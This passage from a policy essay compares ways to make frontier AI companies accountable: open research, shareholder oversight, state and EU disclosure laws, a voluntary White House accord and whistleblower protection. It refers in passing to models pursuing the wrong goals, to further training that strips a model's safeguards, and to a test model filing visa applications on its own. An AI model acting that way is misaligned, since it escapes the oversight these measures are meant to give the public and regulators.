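In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario that Kokotajlo's essay refers to, went much further. Its Plan A proposes that the United States and China regulate advanced AI together and make nearly all AI research visible to each other and the public. Anyone could see whatever an AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. Customers' data would stay private, and model weights would be locked away even from researchers.

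METR, an organisation that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for its recent Frontier Risk Report. It had to show that each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely tied to the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the material. When they could finally talk to a wider group, considerations came up that they had not thought of.

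That experience fits Kantrowitz's view that outsiders find errors which insiders miss. It also shows that an auditor who may ask only prepared questions is a weak substitute for openness, because the auditor has to guess in advance where the problem is. With open research, a scientist could read the training code and notice something nobody had thought to ask about. Competitors, who have the expertise and the motive, could point out when a company broke a rule.

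Under Plan A, the companies would lose most of their trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Keeping the weights secret would stop a thief from copying a finished model, but a government with the published methods and enough chips could train its own. Plan A therefore regulates computing power as well, so its openness depends heavily on the agreement with China. A country that opened its research without such an agreement would help its competitors and get nothing in return. Misuse would also be harder to prevent than under Kokotajlo's earlier proposal, because anybody could run experiments, including further training that might remove a model's safeguards.

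METR's fallback is to place more assessors inside the companies. In its first trial of this, one employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences and could not tell even his manager how it was going.

### Shareholders as overseers

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes accountability through ownership, with one or more companies developing AGI and selling shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rival powers. In his example of a single American company, ordinary shares carry one vote each, a second class carries 10 and a third carries 1,000. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI could buy the others, and founders might get some of the 1,000-vote shares. A cap might limit any one country's holding to 20 per cent. The American government would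 still regulate the company and could halt unsafe development, but it would promise not to seize the company.

Bostrom argues that this would represent the world better than a national project. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so an American state project would exclude the other 95.8 per cent even if it were perfectly democratic at home. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If 4.2 per cent of people share control equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's stocks is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

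This usefully corrects the assumption that a government project must be more democratic, but it measures ownership of the company rather than control. Suppose the founders hold 1 per cent of the shares, with 1,000 votes per share, and the public holds the remaining 99 per cent, with one vote per share. The founders then have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by the public, or 91 per cent of the total. Bostrom's vote numbers are only illustrative, and he would like votes to be spread widely too. But without a limit on the founders' shares, millions of people could own the company and have almost no say in it.

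Shareholders' interests also differ from those of citizens. Shareholders can punish directors by replacing them, but many will prefer to hide a risk if doing so makes the company more valuable. Listing on a stock exchange would help a little, because it brings disclosure duties, extra scrutiny and rules on whistleblowers. Bostrom lists these among the reasons companies have stayed private. One remedy he suggests exploring is listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimize regulation and disclosure, which would remove much of the accountability that investors might otherwise provide.

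Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes the opposite view of ownership. It argues that the first project to build AGI could become so powerful that it effectively governs the world. Company law was not designed to control political power and has never been tested for it. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, make a deal with them or simply ignore them. Forethought therefore prefers a project led by a group of democratic governments, though it holds these conclusions only weakly. It also expects a government to take over a company that is becoming too powerful. If that happened, Bostrom's promise not to seize the company would give shareholders little protection when they most needed it.

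In the less extreme case, where AGI makes a company rich and influential but leaves governments in charge, wide shareholding could modestly supplement regulation but cannot replace it.

### What companies must disclose

American states have moved faster than Congress. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

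California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. About every three months, they must also send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

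That last duty is most relevant to Kokotajlo's argument because it applies before a company releases anything. But the company does the assessment itself, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The law defines a critical incident mostly in terms of death, injury or a serious increase in catastrophic risk, so a test model that files visa applications might well fall outside the definition. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size.

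New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data and give regulators technical documents on request. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties are much larger than California's, but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market, which is the work companies keep most secret.

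Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also override state laws, but it would create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power missing from the transparency laws.

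### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed for Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino describes four layers of protection. A company puts controls on its models during training and use, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

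The accord gained its first deadlines on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its safety controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

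All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said the purpose was to give "the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Yet the auditors report to the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to make their findings public. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the directors who will judge its compliance depend on him for their seats.

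Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, which has led to some famous failures. But a listed company has to publish its auditor's opinion, and its executives can go to prison for false accounts, while the accord has neither safeguard.

The government may learn more than the public. Emil Michael, the under secretary who tightened the Pentagon's rules on research partners, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. In October he and the task force's other leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", which suggests they thought some warnings had come late. But Stan reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it is unclear how its leaders would punish a company that kept quiet. Michael's department also buys AI and is in a legal fight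 with Anthropic, so a company might hesitate to tell him about its failures.

The existing arrangements differ in who learns what, and in whether companies have any choice:

| Arrangement | The public | The government | Outside auditors | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Critical incidents and summaries of internal risk assessments | No audit required | Yes, since January 2026 |
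| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incidents within 72 hours | No audit required | Yes, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Technical documents and serious incidents | No audit required by the Act itself | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
| Early access scheme | Nothing | Some models before release | No role | No |
| White House accord | Timetable for safety controls | No reports required | Whether the controls work | No |

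The binding duties mostly cover incidents and the companies' own documents. Only the accord, which is unenforceable, provides for independent review of the companies' controls.

### Employees who speak up

Employees may therefore be the most likely source of news about a hidden milestone. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not enforce such agreements. That June, he and other current and former AI researchers published a letter pointing out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but that many of the dangers they feared were legal.

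SB 53 partly fixes this. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, and it requires large companies to set up an anonymous internal channel. This is better protection than American intelligence staff have, since their complaints cannot be about policy alone. But SB 53 covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who trains the models would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Since August 2026, European Union law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, though they too need a breach to report.

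An employee protected by SB 53 can take her concern to California's attorney general or to a federal authority. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company has broken the law, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop the company from lawfully and secretly taking a risk that the employee thinks is unacceptable.
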